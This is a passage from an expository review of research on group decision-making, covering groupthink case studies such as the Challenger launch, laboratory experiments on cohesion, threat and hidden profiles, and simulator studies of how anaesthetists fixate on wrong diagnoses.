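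He also found that in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions, members had gone along publicly without being convinced. Janis had thought groupthink worked mostly by sincere persuasion, but Schlesinger, his most vivid witness, was never persuaded.

The most thorough comparison, according to Esser, is a 1992 study by Tetlock, Peterson and three colleagues. They examined ten decisions, Janis's original seven and three more that he had suggested might be groupthink. For each one, they used a standard set of statements about group behavior to record how books and articles described the group. They then compared each pattern with an ideal case of groupthink and an ideal case of careful, "vigilant" decision-making. The results supported all seven of Janis's classifications. Neville Chamberlain's cabinet, which appeased Nazi Germany in 1938 and 1939, also matched groupthink. President Ford's rescue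 of the crew of the *Mayaguez*, a ship that Cambodian forces had seized, and President Carter's failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran did not match it.

Tetlock and colleagues also tested the links in the chain statistically. Faults in a group's structure and procedures strongly predicted the striving for agreement, which predicted the symptoms, which predicted defective decisions. Cohesion and a stressful situation were only weakly linked to the striving for agreement. These estimates can only be rough because they rest on ten decisions. The underlying accounts were also written by people who knew how each decision had turned out.

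There is some evidence for the final link, from a defective process to a bad outcome. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) scored 19 international crises that American presidents handled between 1947 and 1973. The more defects a decision showed, the worse it turned out for American interests and the more it increased international conflict. Janis was testing his own theory, however, so the study was not independent. The link also has exceptions in both directions. Carter's advisers planned carefully and still failed, and Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, lists a study by Yetiv (2003) that found signs of groupthink in American decisions during the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, which ended well.

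### The trouble with cohesion

According to Janis, the main principle of groupthink is that friendliness and team spirit put independent thinking at risk. This part of the theory has the least support. The eight decisions McCauley studied neither confirm nor refute it, because every group was cohesive. Testing whether cohesion is necessary requires groups that were not close, and the few that researchers have found are evidence against Janis's claim.

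Janis considered the Watergate cover-up his best example of groupthink. Raven (1974) mapped the relationships in President Nixon's circle and found that its members were loyal to Nixon and strongly wished to belong, but had little liking for one another. Janis replied that Raven had counted twelve people when a core of five made the decisions, and that those five did get on at the time. He may have been right about who decided, but if an analyst may redraw the group until it is close-knit, no historical case can count against the theory. 't Hart (1990) saw a similar pattern in the Iran–Contra affair, in which members of the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and passed the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. He argued that ties to the leader were enough for groupthink, because officials acted on what they assumed Reagan wanted.

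According to Neck and Moorhead (1992), the jury in the drug-trafficking trial of the car maker John DeLorean met five of the seven conditions for groupthink but showed none of the symptoms. They credited the jury's methodical procedure. In laboratory studies, too, leaders and procedures have had clearer effects than cohesion.

The strongest evidence that closeness is not the problem comes from companies. Peterson, Owens and colleagues (1998), in *Group Dynamics in Top Management Teams*, studied the leaders of seven Fortune 500 companies, once when the team was succeeding and once when it was failing. Comparing each company with itself removes some of the differences between firms and industries that would confuse a comparison of successful and failing companies. The failing teams resembled Janis's picture of groupthink and the successful ones his picture of vigilance, but other theories of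 group decision-making fitted better. Successful teams were often cohesive, took risks and had strong, opinionated leaders, while some failing ones argued until they split into factions. Success may have produced some of this pattern, since colleagues get on more easily when the company is doing well, but the findings are still hard to reconcile with a warning against team spirit.

### What the archives added

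Janis worked largely from memoirs and histories published within a few years of the events. Kramer (1998) re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam using declassified documents, and Rose summarises the findings as evidence of political considerations, not necessarily groupthink. Kramer argued that Kennedy and Johnson judged their options mainly by how much each would hurt them politically, and that their advisers' wish to stay united mattered less than Janis had believed.

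Vietnam shows most clearly the difference between group pressure and a leader's own motives. Janis relied on James Thomson, a historian who had worked in the White House and the State Department, for his account of how Johnson's circle tamed its doubters. Members could express doubts as long as they kept them inside the group and did not challenge its basic assumptions. Johnson greeted one doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, with "here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Janis saw this as social pressure that kept a failing policy in place. But if Johnson believed that withdrawal would ruin him, he had a reason to escalate that no discussion of bombing targets would address. Better meetings might then have given him a more accurate view of the war and still led to the same decision.

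The political and groupthink explanations may overlap. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, report Kramer's suggestion that the wish to keep political power may itself produce groupthink in government. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) proposes a different group mechanism, tracing both decisions to a "runaway norm", a shared standard of conduct that escalated.

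Esser counted ten confirmed groupthink cases and five vigilant ones in all the case analyses up to 1998. Seven of the ten are decisions that Janis had examined or proposed. The other three are a dispute over building a gymnasium on the site of the 1970 shootings at Kent State University, Iran–Contra, and the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The tally can't show how common groupthink is, because the fifteen decisions were not a random sample. The analysts also didn't apply Janis's own strict test to each of them.

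### *Challenger*: one launch and two explanations

*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew, because a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets had failed in the cold. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised against launching at such low temperatures. NASA managers challenged the advice by telephone, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it after conferring privately.

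Esser and Lindoerfer (1989) tested the groupthink explanation by coding statements in the presidential commission's report on the Challenger accident. Of the 88 statements relevant to the theory, twice as many pointed to groupthink as pointed away from it. The ratio rose during the 24 hours before launch and then stayed high. Aldag and Fuller object that the report contained nothing about how cohesive the group was, and that any group nearing a deadline settles on an answer. Esser and Lindoerfer conceded that their evidence might fit any theory of poor decision-making, since they had no other decision for comparison.

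Analysts also disagree about which symptoms were present. Moorhead, Ference and Neck (1991) found all eight in the commission's report. In a later analysis, Esser found five, all except the illusion of invulnerability, the belief in the group's morality and the stereotypes. According to Rose, Maier (2002) examined two symptoms and concluded that this was not groupthink. If careful readers of the same report can't agree on whether the group felt invulnerable, that symptom is too loosely defined to settle whether groupthink occurred.

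In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation, the normalisation of deviance. After earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the booster seals that the design did not allow for. They studied it and judged it an acceptable risk, and the flights continued. Each safe return made further damage seem more normal, until people expected the shuttle to survive damage that would once have alarmed them. On the evening before the launch, people at NASA and Thiokol treated the seals as a familiar problem and applied their usual rules, which required firmer data than the worried engineers had.

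Vaughan's explanation covers a whole organisation over years, whereas groupthink describes a small group over a few hours. Groupthink fits the reversal, when managers overrode the engineers' stated objection. It fits less well in that the group was spread over two organisations and several sites, joined by telephone, and the engineers had not censored themselves at the start. Vaughan explains better why the objection seemed so weak. Most of those involved sincerely believed that the seals had a margin of safety, because they had accepted the same damage on earlier flights, so they already agreed before any pressure that night. In this report's terms, they shared a mental model that was wrong but had a long record of apparent success.

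The explanations also point to different precautions. Someone assigned to criticise the plan at the meeting might have stopped the launch if the trouble was groupthink. If the trouble was years of accepted damage, the critic would have needed to come much earlier and ask why engineers were calling it normal. Vaughan also worked back from a disaster, and organisations accept many small departures from a design that never lead to one. Both accounts could be right, since a belief formed over years that the damage was normal could have made it easier to press the doubters that night.

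### Objections and a limited defence

Cases chosen for their bad outcomes make a poor foundation for a theory. If pressure to agree were present in 80% of all high-level decisions, good and bad, a researcher who examined ten fiascos would find it in about eight and might well take it for the cause. Janis saw the need for comparison, but he included only two successes and chose them for contrast. Aldag and Fuller go further and argue that a focus on fiascos makes it impossible to learn even what causes fiascos.

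Hindsight also affects how people read the evidence. Aldag and Fuller cite experiments in which people who learned that a group had failed inferred that its process had been bad. People may see the same confident meeting as resolute or deluded depending on whether the plan succeeded. This bias weakens every coding study of historical accounts, even the careful ones.

Some of the links may also be true by definition. A leader who presses his own plan and cuts off discussion of alternatives has already made the survey of alternatives incomplete, so we learn little from finding the two together. This problem is greatest for directive leadership, the best-supported condition in the theory.

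It's also hard to say what groupthink predicts that other explanations don't. Most groups that solve a problem come to believe in their answer and put some pressure on holdouts. Aldag and Fuller regard self-censorship and mindguards as more distinctive. Whyte (1989) argued that the usual fiascos could result from how a group frames its choice, for instance as a choice between losses, combined with the way discussion tends to push a group towards a more extreme position. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, finds at least four meanings of the word. The loosest covers any group process that comes before a bad decision, which makes groupthink the cause of every group failure by definition.

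Defenders of the theory mostly weaken its claims. Turner and Pratkanis describe a strict reading, in which groupthink needs all the conditions together, and an additive one, in which it grows stronger with each condition. They found no published study that supports either reading, and none that supports the whole sequence of causes. That leaves a liberal reading, in which the result depends on the mix of conditions in each case. Esser and Lindoerfer similarly treated groupthink as a syndrome that analysts can recognise without every symptom. These looser readings fit the evidence better, but they give up the test that Janis insisted on and make the theory harder to refute.

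In 1998 Esser thought it was too early to judge the theory, but that it had been useful in giving researchers ideas to test. Even Aldag, who thinks the theory is popular mostly because of its good stories, accepts that Janis made people alert to the ways a group can go wrong and gave advice that may help a group under severe stress. Much of that advice concerns what leaders do and how meetings run, where the evidence from cases is strongest, and it can be sound even if cohesion turns out to be harmless. Janis himself warned that airing every objection could lead to long and harmful debates when a crisis calls for an immediate answer.

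## Laboratory experiments on cohesion, dissent and unshared information

In historical cases, a close group, a domineering leader and a frightening situation usually occur together, so researchers can't separate their effects. To separate them, experimenters form small groups, usually of students, change one condition at a time and score the groups' decisions.

### Cohesion and threat

If Janis was right, a cohesive group under threat should make worse decisions than a group that is only cohesive or only threatened. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) tested this in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* by varying cohesion and threat independently, which earlier experimenters had not done.

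In the experiment, 180 undergraduates worked in 60 groups of three on a problem set in a car factory, where workers who assemble instrument panels are falling behind because work piles up in front of an ageing colleague called Joe. Two judges scored the solutions from 1 to 7. Hiring more workers scored 1, because the case materials rule it out. Removing Joe from his station scored 3, and groups tend to settle on this answer if nobody encourages them to look further. Rotating the workers every hour, so that nothing piles up, scored 7.

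To make a group cohesive, the researchers gave its members name tags with a group name such as "Barracuda" and had them spend five minutes listing what they had in common. Members of the other groups listed their differences. To create a threat, the researchers set up a video camera and said that they would show tapes of badly functioning groups to students and company trainees. The unthreatened groups heard that they were trying out a new case. The average scores were:

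| | Low threat | High threat |
|---|---|---|
| Low cohesion | 2.32 | 3.87 |
| High cohesion | 3.40 | 2.39 |

Under threat, cohesive groups scored about one and a half points lower than the others. Without threat they scored about one point higher, but that difference was not statistically significant. The interaction between cohesion and threat explains about 14% of the variation in quality left after removing their separate effects. This was the first experiment to link Janis's conditions to worse decisions. But groups with neither condition did just as badly as groups with both, so a poor decision alone is not a sign of groupthink.

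The students' reports fitted the theory less well. Members of cohesive groups were more confident in their solution and thought it less risky, as Janis would expect, but they also felt more comfortable raising objections. Threatened groups listed more thoughts in favour of their solution and were, if anything, less annoyed by dissent. No symptom was strongest in the groups that were both cohesive and threatened, and the conditions did not change how many alternatives members listed or how many facts they remembered. Turner and colleagues point out that a group affected by groupthink might not notice or admit its symptoms. That is plausible, but if so, questionnaires can provide little evidence against the theory.

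It is also unclear how cohesive the cohesive groups were. In the first experiment, their members did not report feeling closer to one another than members of the other groups did. A second experiment, with 24 groups, repeated the name tags and lists and used two established questionnaires, which did detect a difference. On one, scored from 3 to 21, cohesive groups averaged 17.6 and the others 15.2. The experiment therefore compared students who got on well with students who got on slightly less well, and none of the groups had a shared history like that of a presidential cabinet.

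The third experiment tested why combining cohesion and threat might harm performance. Turner and colleagues suspected that members of a group with an identity want to protect its image, so if they expect to fail, they may hold back in order to have something other than their ability to blame. An outside excuse should then remove the need to hold back. All 41 groups in this experiment received the cohesion treatment. Unthreatened groups averaged 3.66 and threatened groups 2.17. A third set of groups faced the same threat but worked with background music, which the experimenters described as distracting and harmful to performance. These groups averaged 3.68. In a pretest with 40 groups, the music had not affected performance, so the excuse seems to explain the higher score.

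If this explanation is right, the harmful threat is embarrassment rather than danger. A control-room crew worried about how an inquiry will judge it may then be at more risk of groupthink than one worried only about the plant. The three experiments can't show this directly because none of them put anyone in danger.

### Which of Janis's conditions had effects

Esser reviewed 11 laboratory studies of groupthink, including this one. They tested four of Janis's main conditions as follows:

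| Condition | Studies | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 7 | Two found no effect, one found an effect in the wrong direction, four gave weak or mixed support |
| A leader who pushes a view or dominates | 5 | Four supported the theory, one was mixed |
| Poor procedures for deciding | 4 | Three supported the theory, one found no effect |
| Insulation from outsiders | 1 | Mixed |

This agrees with the case studies, in which cohesion was also the weakest part of the theory. A separate meta-analysis by Mullen and colleagues (1994) of nine experiments found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality. Its results weakly suggested that cohesion might do harm in large groups and when it rests on members liking one another rather than on commitment to the task.

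Experiments show that a directive leader can narrow a group's discussion. Flowers (1977) trained some leaders to be directive and others to encourage participation, then gave their groups a case about a school in crisis. Groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts, whether the members were friends or strangers. Leana (1985) asked groups which employees a struggling company should lay off. Groups tended to accept a directive leader's choice, but their members privately agreed with the decision less than members of other groups did with theirs.

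However, none of the five leadership studies shows that directive leaders cause worse decisions. Three did not score decision quality, and the other two reported no effect of leadership on it. The studies support the claim that directive leaders shorten the list of options and facts, but the claim that a shorter list leads to worse choices rests on other evidence.

There is some evidence that a group's procedures can lead to worse decisions. Callaway and Esser (1984) found that cohesive groups without instructions to consider alternatives disagreed least and made the worst decisions. This result emerged only after they regrouped the data by how cohesive members said they felt, so it is less convincing than a result from the original design. Kameda and Sugimori (1993) found that groups made worse decisions when they had to be unanimous than when a majority was enough.

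Accountability had the opposite effect to Turner and colleagues' video camera. Kroon, 't Hart and van Kreveld (1991) asked students to act as prison administrators during a riot. Groups whose members expected to answer for their decisions found it harder to agree, took fewer risks and decided better. Both treatments exposed people to judgment by others, so it is not obvious why one helped and the other harmed. Perhaps the difference is that groups on camera risked being held up as an example of failure. A single judge scored the decisions in the prison study, so the scores may be unreliable.

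Measurement is a problem throughout this research. One commercial questionnaire on the eight symptoms of groupthink has reliabilities of only 0.02 to 0.46 for individual symptoms, so answers to questions about the same symptom are only weakly correlated. Studies that use such scales could easily miss a real effect.

### Facts that only one person holds

Flowers, Leana, and Fodor and Smith (1982) gave each group member some facts that the others lacked. They could then count how many of these facts members shared, which is a more objective measure of withheld information than a questionnaire. Another line of research uses the same method to test whether a group can go wrong without a domineering leader, a threat or particular closeness among its members.

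Psychologists call the task a hidden profile. The facts favour one option, but they are spread among the members so that each member alone sees a better case for another. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, illustrate it with seven facts for one option and four for the other, spread among three people. Suppose a third operator joins the two in the control room, and they must decide whether the alarm means a leak or a faulty sensor. All 11 facts are equally convincing. All three operators know the four facts that suggest a faulty sensor, such as its two failures last winter. They also all know one fact that suggests a leak, and each knows two more that the others don't, such as the odd sound of a pump.

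| | Facts for a leak | Facts for a faulty sensor | Seems more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operator | 1, 2, 3 | A, B, C, D | Faulty sensor, 4 to 3 |
| Second operator | 1, 4, 5 | A, B, C, D | Faulty sensor, 4 to 3 |
| Third operator | 1, 6, 7 | A, B, C, D | Faulty sensor, 4 to 3 |
| All three together | 1 to 7 | A, B, C, D | Leak, 7 to 4 |

All three reach the same wrong diagnosis for good reasons, but they could correct it quickly. If each operator mentioned just one fact that the others lack, everyone would know five facts pointing to a leak and four pointing to a faulty sensor.

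Facts that everyone knows have more chances to come up. Suppose each operator mentions any given fact with a probability of 30%, whichever diagnosis it supports. A fact that one person holds comes up 30% of the time. A fact that all three hold comes up unless all three leave it out, so its probability is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. On average, the crew will then mention 2.6 of the four facts for a faulty sensor and 2.5 of the seven facts for a leak. The discussion slightly favours the wrong diagnosis, even though nobody is hiding anything. In this example, the discussion favours the leak only if operators mention more than about 38% of what they know.

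Stasser and Titus tested the idea with groups of four students who chose a student body president from three invented candidates. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad and four neutral, while B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral. In some groups every member read everything, while in the rest each member read only two of A's good points but all of A's bad ones. Some of these latter groups received facts that made B look best to every member. The experimenters warned everyone that other members might have different information.

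When every member had read all the facts, 83% of groups chose A. When the facts were divided among members, only 18% did, and discussion did not correct the error. In groups where each member's facts favoured B, 61% of members preferred B before discussion and 75% afterwards. Members also came away remembering more of the winning option's good points, most of which they had known beforehand, but no more of its faults.

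Of the 56 groups, 52 chose a candidate who had the most support, or was tied for the most, before discussion. A vote at that point would have produced nearly the same decisions.

### Why talking doesn't bring the facts out

Other researchers soon replicated this failure. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies from 25 years of this research. Groups focused on what all their members already knew, and groups with hidden profiles were far less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone had all the facts. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked mostly about facts that everyone had, but only the amount of discussion of unshared facts affected the quality of the decision.

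Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, repeated the task but offered money for the right choice and gave each characteristic a numerical rating, so that members had less room to disagree about its value. The groups still picked the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing, so lack of effort is not the main explanation. Lightle and colleagues attribute part of the problem to members forgetting information that they could otherwise have shared.

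People's first preferences also shape the discussion. Some groups start by comparing preferences and look for a compromise before they have heard the evidence. When members do discuss facts, they tend to bring up those that support their own choice, partly because these come to mind more easily and partly because people expect one another to argue for a side. Even sharing every fact may not be enough, because a member who already favours the faulty sensor may hear about the pump's odd sound and decide that it means little. Researchers who compared groups with individuals estimate that almost half of groups would fail for this reason even if they exchanged every relevant fact. Klocke (2007), in *Decision Making in Small Groups*, adds that members have to take in and understand a new fact before it can affect the decision.

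Repeating what others know also brings a social reward. People tend to think better of a colleague who tells them something they can confirm, and their nods make the colleague more confident. Those the group already regards as experts or leaders need this approval less, and they do mention more of what only they know. The junior operator who heard the pump has the strongest reason to stick to familiar information, because he needs the approval most and would suffer most if nobody could back him up.

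This explanation doesn't require fear of the leader or a wish for harmony, so it differs from Janis's account of a close group that strives for unanimity. The operator in a hidden profile may be willing to disagree, but he agrees with his colleagues' diagnosis because he doesn't know that they lack his two facts.

### Disagreement when nobody is right

Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help. They divided the facts in some groups so that two members would lean towards B and two towards C. Only 12% of these groups chose A, compared with 24% of groups in which every member's facts favoured B, but the difference was not significant. This was a weak test because the facts only loosely determined members' preferences. All seven groups that chose A despite the divided facts happened to include at least two members who favoured A from the start.

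In *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*, Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2001) asked groups of three to choose among three candidates for a professorship. Half of the groups whose members each preferred a different candidate chose the best one, against 5% of groups with a single dissenter and none of the unanimous groups. This test had a different weakness. When three people each prefer a different one of three candidates, one of them must already prefer the best, so the benefit could have come from that person's presence rather than from the disagreement.

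Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, solved this by adding a fourth candidate. Their groups of three chose a pilot for an airline. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. Each member saw three good and three bad points for the best candidate, and four good and two bad for each of the others. After reading the facts, every member privately named a favourite, and the researchers used these real preferences to form the groups. The results for 135 groups were:

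| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All members preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed and nobody was right | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed and one was right | 42 | 62% |
| Every member had all the facts | 19 | 100% |

The first two rows come close to the comparison that studies of shared mental models have lacked. In both sets of groups, every member was wrong at the start and had facts of equal quality. The main difference is that members agreed in one set and disagreed in the other. Agreement itself therefore seems to have done harm, by removing the reason to look further. The disagreeing groups did better even though none of their members knew the answer at the start.

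The evidence for that comparison is thin, though. It depends on two successes among 28 groups and 12 among 46. The researchers' test gives a probability of 0.044 that a difference this large would arise by chance, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives about 0.065. The researchers also did not assign people to groups entirely at random, because they formed unanimous groups whenever people's preferences allowed it. Among groups whose members disagreed but all preferred a wrong candidate, 74% still chose a wrong one.

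The advantage of having one member who was right is much larger and statistically stronger. Some of it may come from ability, since those members had picked the best candidate from facts that made the other candidates look better. They may also have argued well. The size of the disagreement made no difference, as groups with a single dissenter did as well as groups in which all three members preferred different candidates (44% and 43%).

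Video recordings show how disagreement helped. Groups with dissent talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for unanimous groups. They also brought up 71% of the available facts, compared with 54% for unanimous groups, and repeated them about twice as often. In one unanimous group, members mentioned no facts and stopped once they had compared preferences and seen that they agreed. Four unanimous groups never mentioned the best candidate.

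Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested statistically which of these changes accounted for the better decisions. The groups that disagreed spent more time on the best candidate, mainly because they discussed everything more thoroughly, and this extra time explained their advantage. Dissent also reduced the discussion's bias towards familiar facts and members' own preferences, but this mattered less. The analysis can't prove the order of causes, since a group that happens to notice the best candidate will also talk about it more.

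The dissent was authentic because members argued for a candidate they really preferred. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a leader assigns someone to play devil's advocate.

### From the laboratory to an emergency

Hidden-profile experiments show that groups can fail to correct a mistake their members share. They don't show how often this happens outside the laboratory, because the experimenters arrange the facts so that almost everyone starts out wrong. In ordinary work, the facts everyone knows probably support the right conclusion most of the time, so a crew that trusts its first shared impression will usually do well. The experiments are most relevant to unusual emergencies, in which the familiar signs suggest a familiar fault and each of the few signs of something new is known to a different person.

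Experimenters also know the right answer, and in the pilot task Schulz-Hardt and colleagues told the groups that one candidate was clearly best and that they had to find out who it was. A crew in an emergency may not know that there is a better explanation to look for, so laboratory results could understate the risk that a crew stops looking too early. On the other hand, experimental groups receive their facts once and can't gather more. Operators can go and look at the pipe, and a leak will keep producing signs.

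Memory may also be less of a problem in a control room than in these experiments. Stasser and Titus collected the candidates' descriptions before the discussion, and participants in the pilot experiment had to memorise theirs. In a control room, the gauges remain visible and a written log keeps early readings available. But sounds, smells and telephone calls leave no such record, and only one person may have noticed them.

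Time pressure probably makes teams rely even more on information they already share. According to *Shared Information Bias*, a University of Kansas textbook chapter, groups that want to reach a conclusion quickly, for instance because they are short of time, rely more on facts that everyone knows. In the pilot experiment, the benefit of disagreement also took 11 more minutes of discussion. A ministry with a day to respond has time for that, but a team whose patient has stopped breathing does not. For the fastest emergencies, the experiments are more relevant to the planning beforehand, when a team still has time to argue.

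Most of the participants were students who had never met, and it is hard to say which way this biases the results. Members of real teams know each other's skills and whom to ask. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a murder-mystery task in which they had to identify a suspect. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues. When members held different clues, groups of acquaintances did best, as did groups of two acquaintances and a stranger. The strangers tended to add up their opinions, while the acquaintances pooled their information. Familiarity seems to have helped when members had different information to share, which is further evidence against treating closeness as the danger.

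However, years of working together can also give people the same training and habits, which an hour in a laboratory can't reproduce. *Quality of group decisions by board members* (Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues, 2021) describes a hidden-profile experiment with board members rather than students. Board members are used to deciding in groups, but they usually have time to read the papers first. A crew with an alarm sounding has to work out what is happening while already acting on a first guess.

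## Simulated emergencies: how clinicians hold on to a wrong diagnosis

Medical simulators put clinicians in the position of acting on a first guess while the patient gets worse. The patient is a computer-controlled mannequin, and the people running the exercise can change its pulse, blood pressure and breathing as the doctor works. They know the right diagnosis because they chose what would go wrong, and they can give the same emergency to many doctors.

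Fixation was common in early simulator work. In *Anesthesiologists' management of simulated critical incidents*, 63% of participants fixated or failed to revise a plan when the signs did not fit it. Only 40% correctly diagnosed a simulated anaphylactic reaction, a severe allergic response. Participants who gathered more information were right more often.

### Three forms of fixation

Ortega and Nasrullah (2019), in *On Reducing Fixation Errors*, describe three forms that the error takes in anaesthesia.

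A team makes a "this and only this" error when it considers only one explanation. In one example, a healthy middle-aged man came in for oral surgery. After a clinician passed a breathing tube through his nose into his windpipe, the team had trouble getting air into his lungs. They attributed this to bronchospasm, a tightening of the airways, and did not consider that the tube might have kinked. The man died from lack of oxygen.

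In an "everything but this" error, the team overlooks the correct explanation. An eight-year-old boy needed intravenous feeding after complications from an appendectomy, and through a series of errors he received a mixture with ten times the prescribed potassium. His heart stopped. The team tried hard to revive him but never considered excess potassium as the cause, and he died.

Clinicians make an "everything is okay" error when they don't accept that there is a problem. An anaesthetist might see the oxygen reading fall, decide that the probe has slipped on the patient's finger, and carry on. Ortega and Nasrullah advise clinicians to consider a false reading last. Two control-room operators who blame a faulty sensor while a pipe leaks are making the same error.

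The categories overlap. The team that saw only bronchospasm also missed the correct explanation, so its error fits two categories. It is also unclear whether the boy's team was strictly fixated. If nothing had pointed to the infusion, they had no evidence to ignore, though it is easy to call them fixated once an inquiry has found the potassium.

### Thirty-nine doctors and a blocked tube

A fatal case can't show how many other doctors would have made the right diagnosis. For *Into the big muddy and out again* (2003), Rudolph gave 39 doctors the same simulated emergency and recorded how each handled it. Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll turned her results into a mathematical model in *Modeling the Dynamics of Time-pressured Diagnostic Sensemaking* (2007) and *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (2008), and published it in 2009 as *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving*.

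The participants were advanced anaesthesia residents, doctors in specialist training, at several teaching hospitals. The exercise was part of their required training and lasted about 25 minutes. Each resident took over the anaesthesia of a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix out. Soon her blood oxygen began to fall because mucus she had exhaled was partly blocking the breathing tube and too little air was reaching her lungs. An asthma attack, a collapsed lung and too small a dose of muscle relaxant were also plausible causes, but some sign contradicted each. Treating anything other than the blockage brought no lasting improvement.

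Rudolph tracked what the residents said about diagnoses, treatments and tests as they worked, and afterwards went through the video with them. She sorted them into four groups:

| | Stalled | Fixated | Vagabonding | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 2 | 11 | 17 | 9 |
| Solved the breathing problem | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Different diagnoses considered (average) | 1.5 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| Times they considered their favourite diagnosis (average) | 3.0 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
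| Different treatment steps for a diagnosis (average) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

The stalled residents could hardly form a diagnosis, so they had nothing to act on. The fixated ones quickly settled on a plausible but wrong diagnosis. They briefly considered other diagnoses, but kept returning to the first and mostly repeated the same treatment.

The largest group of residents jumped from one reasonable diagnosis to the next without testing any of them properly, something that advice on fixation rarely mentions. Rudolph called this diagnostic vagabonding, after a pattern the psychologist Dietrich Dörner had seen in public officials. They considered more diagnoses than any other group, but none of these residents solved the problem. The adaptive residents considered nearly as many diagnoses, but worked through more than twice as many steps for a diagnosis, so they could rule it out before moving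 on.

Rudolph drew up the categories from the same recordings that she then sorted, so most of the differences in the table follow partly from how she defined the categories. Success depends less on those definitions, but she could see who had succeeded while sorting. The proportions also come from one scenario, in which the true cause was easy to mistake for several others, so they don't show that 28% of anaesthetists would fixate in an ordinary emergency.

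### How confidence feeds on itself

The model follows one doctor minute by minute. She begins with a leading diagnosis, which she gives a plausibility of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

She works through the standard tests and treatments for the diagnosis, and each step produces cues, such as whether the patient responds to a drug. In the model, cues also have a value between 0 and 1. They start neutral, and as she completes more steps they move towards 1 if the diagnosis is right and towards 0 if it is wrong. In the baseline version, she takes about eight minutes to complete 63% of the steps.

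She reads the cues in the light of what she already believes. If P is the plausibility of her leading diagnosis, then

weight on cues = (1 − P)^k

new assessment = weight × cues + (1 − weight)

The more convinced the simulated doctor is of her diagnosis, the less weight she gives the cues. The remaining weight goes to the assumption that she is right, which has a value of 1. The number k sets how strongly her belief affects her reading of the cues, and only k differs between the fixated, adaptive and vagabonding doctors in the main simulations.

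Over the next couple of minutes, her belief moves towards the new assessment. As her belief grows stronger, she gives less weight to the next cues, which raises her next assessment, and so on. Morrison and colleagues call this the self-fulfilling interpretation loop.

Meanwhile, the plausibility of a second diagnosis rises from zero. It rises at full speed while the leading diagnosis has a plausibility of 0.5 or less, and more slowly above that. Confidence in the leading diagnosis therefore makes it harder to displace, because the doctor both discounts contrary cues and is slower to search for alternatives. If the second diagnosis becomes more plausible than the first, the doctor switches to it and starts its tests from the beginning, and the plausibility of a new alternative begins to rise.

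Suppose she gives her diagnosis a plausibility of 0.8 and every cue now points against it. The table shows her new assessment, depending on which type of doctor she is. The last column is calculated from the equations for a wrong first diagnosis that starts at a plausibility of 0.5.

| Type of doctor | k | Weight on cues at P = 0.8 | New assessment if all cues are against | What happens to a wrong first diagnosis |
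|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagabonding | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.21 | Dropped after about two and a half minutes |
| Adaptive | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Dropped after about four minutes |
| Fixated | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | Still leading after 25 minutes, with a plausibility of 0.93 |

Completely contrary evidence leaves a fixated doctor's belief unchanged, and any evidence less contrary than that strengthens it. Her confidence grows fastest at the beginning, when she has done few tests and the cues are still nearly neutral. By the time the tests clearly count against her diagnosis, she gives them little weight.

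### Why too much doubt also fails

The vagabonding doctor abandons a wrong diagnosis soonest, but because she can't tell early on whether a diagnosis is wrong, she gives up the right one just as quickly.

Morrison and colleagues had every simulated doctor consider diagnoses in the same order, with the fourth one correct. The adaptive doctor rejects the first three and keeps the fourth long enough for tests to confirm it, after which the self-fulfilling loop works in her favour. The vagabonding doctor also reaches the fourth, but her next idea becomes plausible faster than the confirming cues arrive, and she is too impatient to wait for them, so she drops the correct diagnosis for a fifth. When she abandons her first diagnosis, she has completed only a little over a quarter of its steps, or about one of a typical four.

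Some bias towards one's own diagnosis is therefore useful, since it keeps a doctor on one course until there is evidence to judge it by. Acting faster can have the same effect. With k at 0.15, the simulated doctor finds the right diagnosis if working through the steps takes less than about seven minutes instead of eight. A small delay in getting a test done could therefore explain why one doctor finds the diagnosis and another, who reasons in the same way, never settles on one.

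Morrison and colleagues suggest that training doctors too successfully against fixation could push them into vagabonding. That would be a serious problem for methods that only encourage teams to raise more alternatives, but nobody has shown that it happens. The model's builders adjusted it to fit the 39 residents, so the residents' behaviour can't also serve as a test of it. The builders acknowledge that slowing the search for alternatives could have produced fixation without any bias in reading cues, and that there is too little data to choose between such versions. The simulated fixated doctor never leaves her first diagnosis, whereas the real ones considered nearly four on average and kept coming back to one. The model does show that a single difference in how people read evidence would be enough to produce three of the four patterns.

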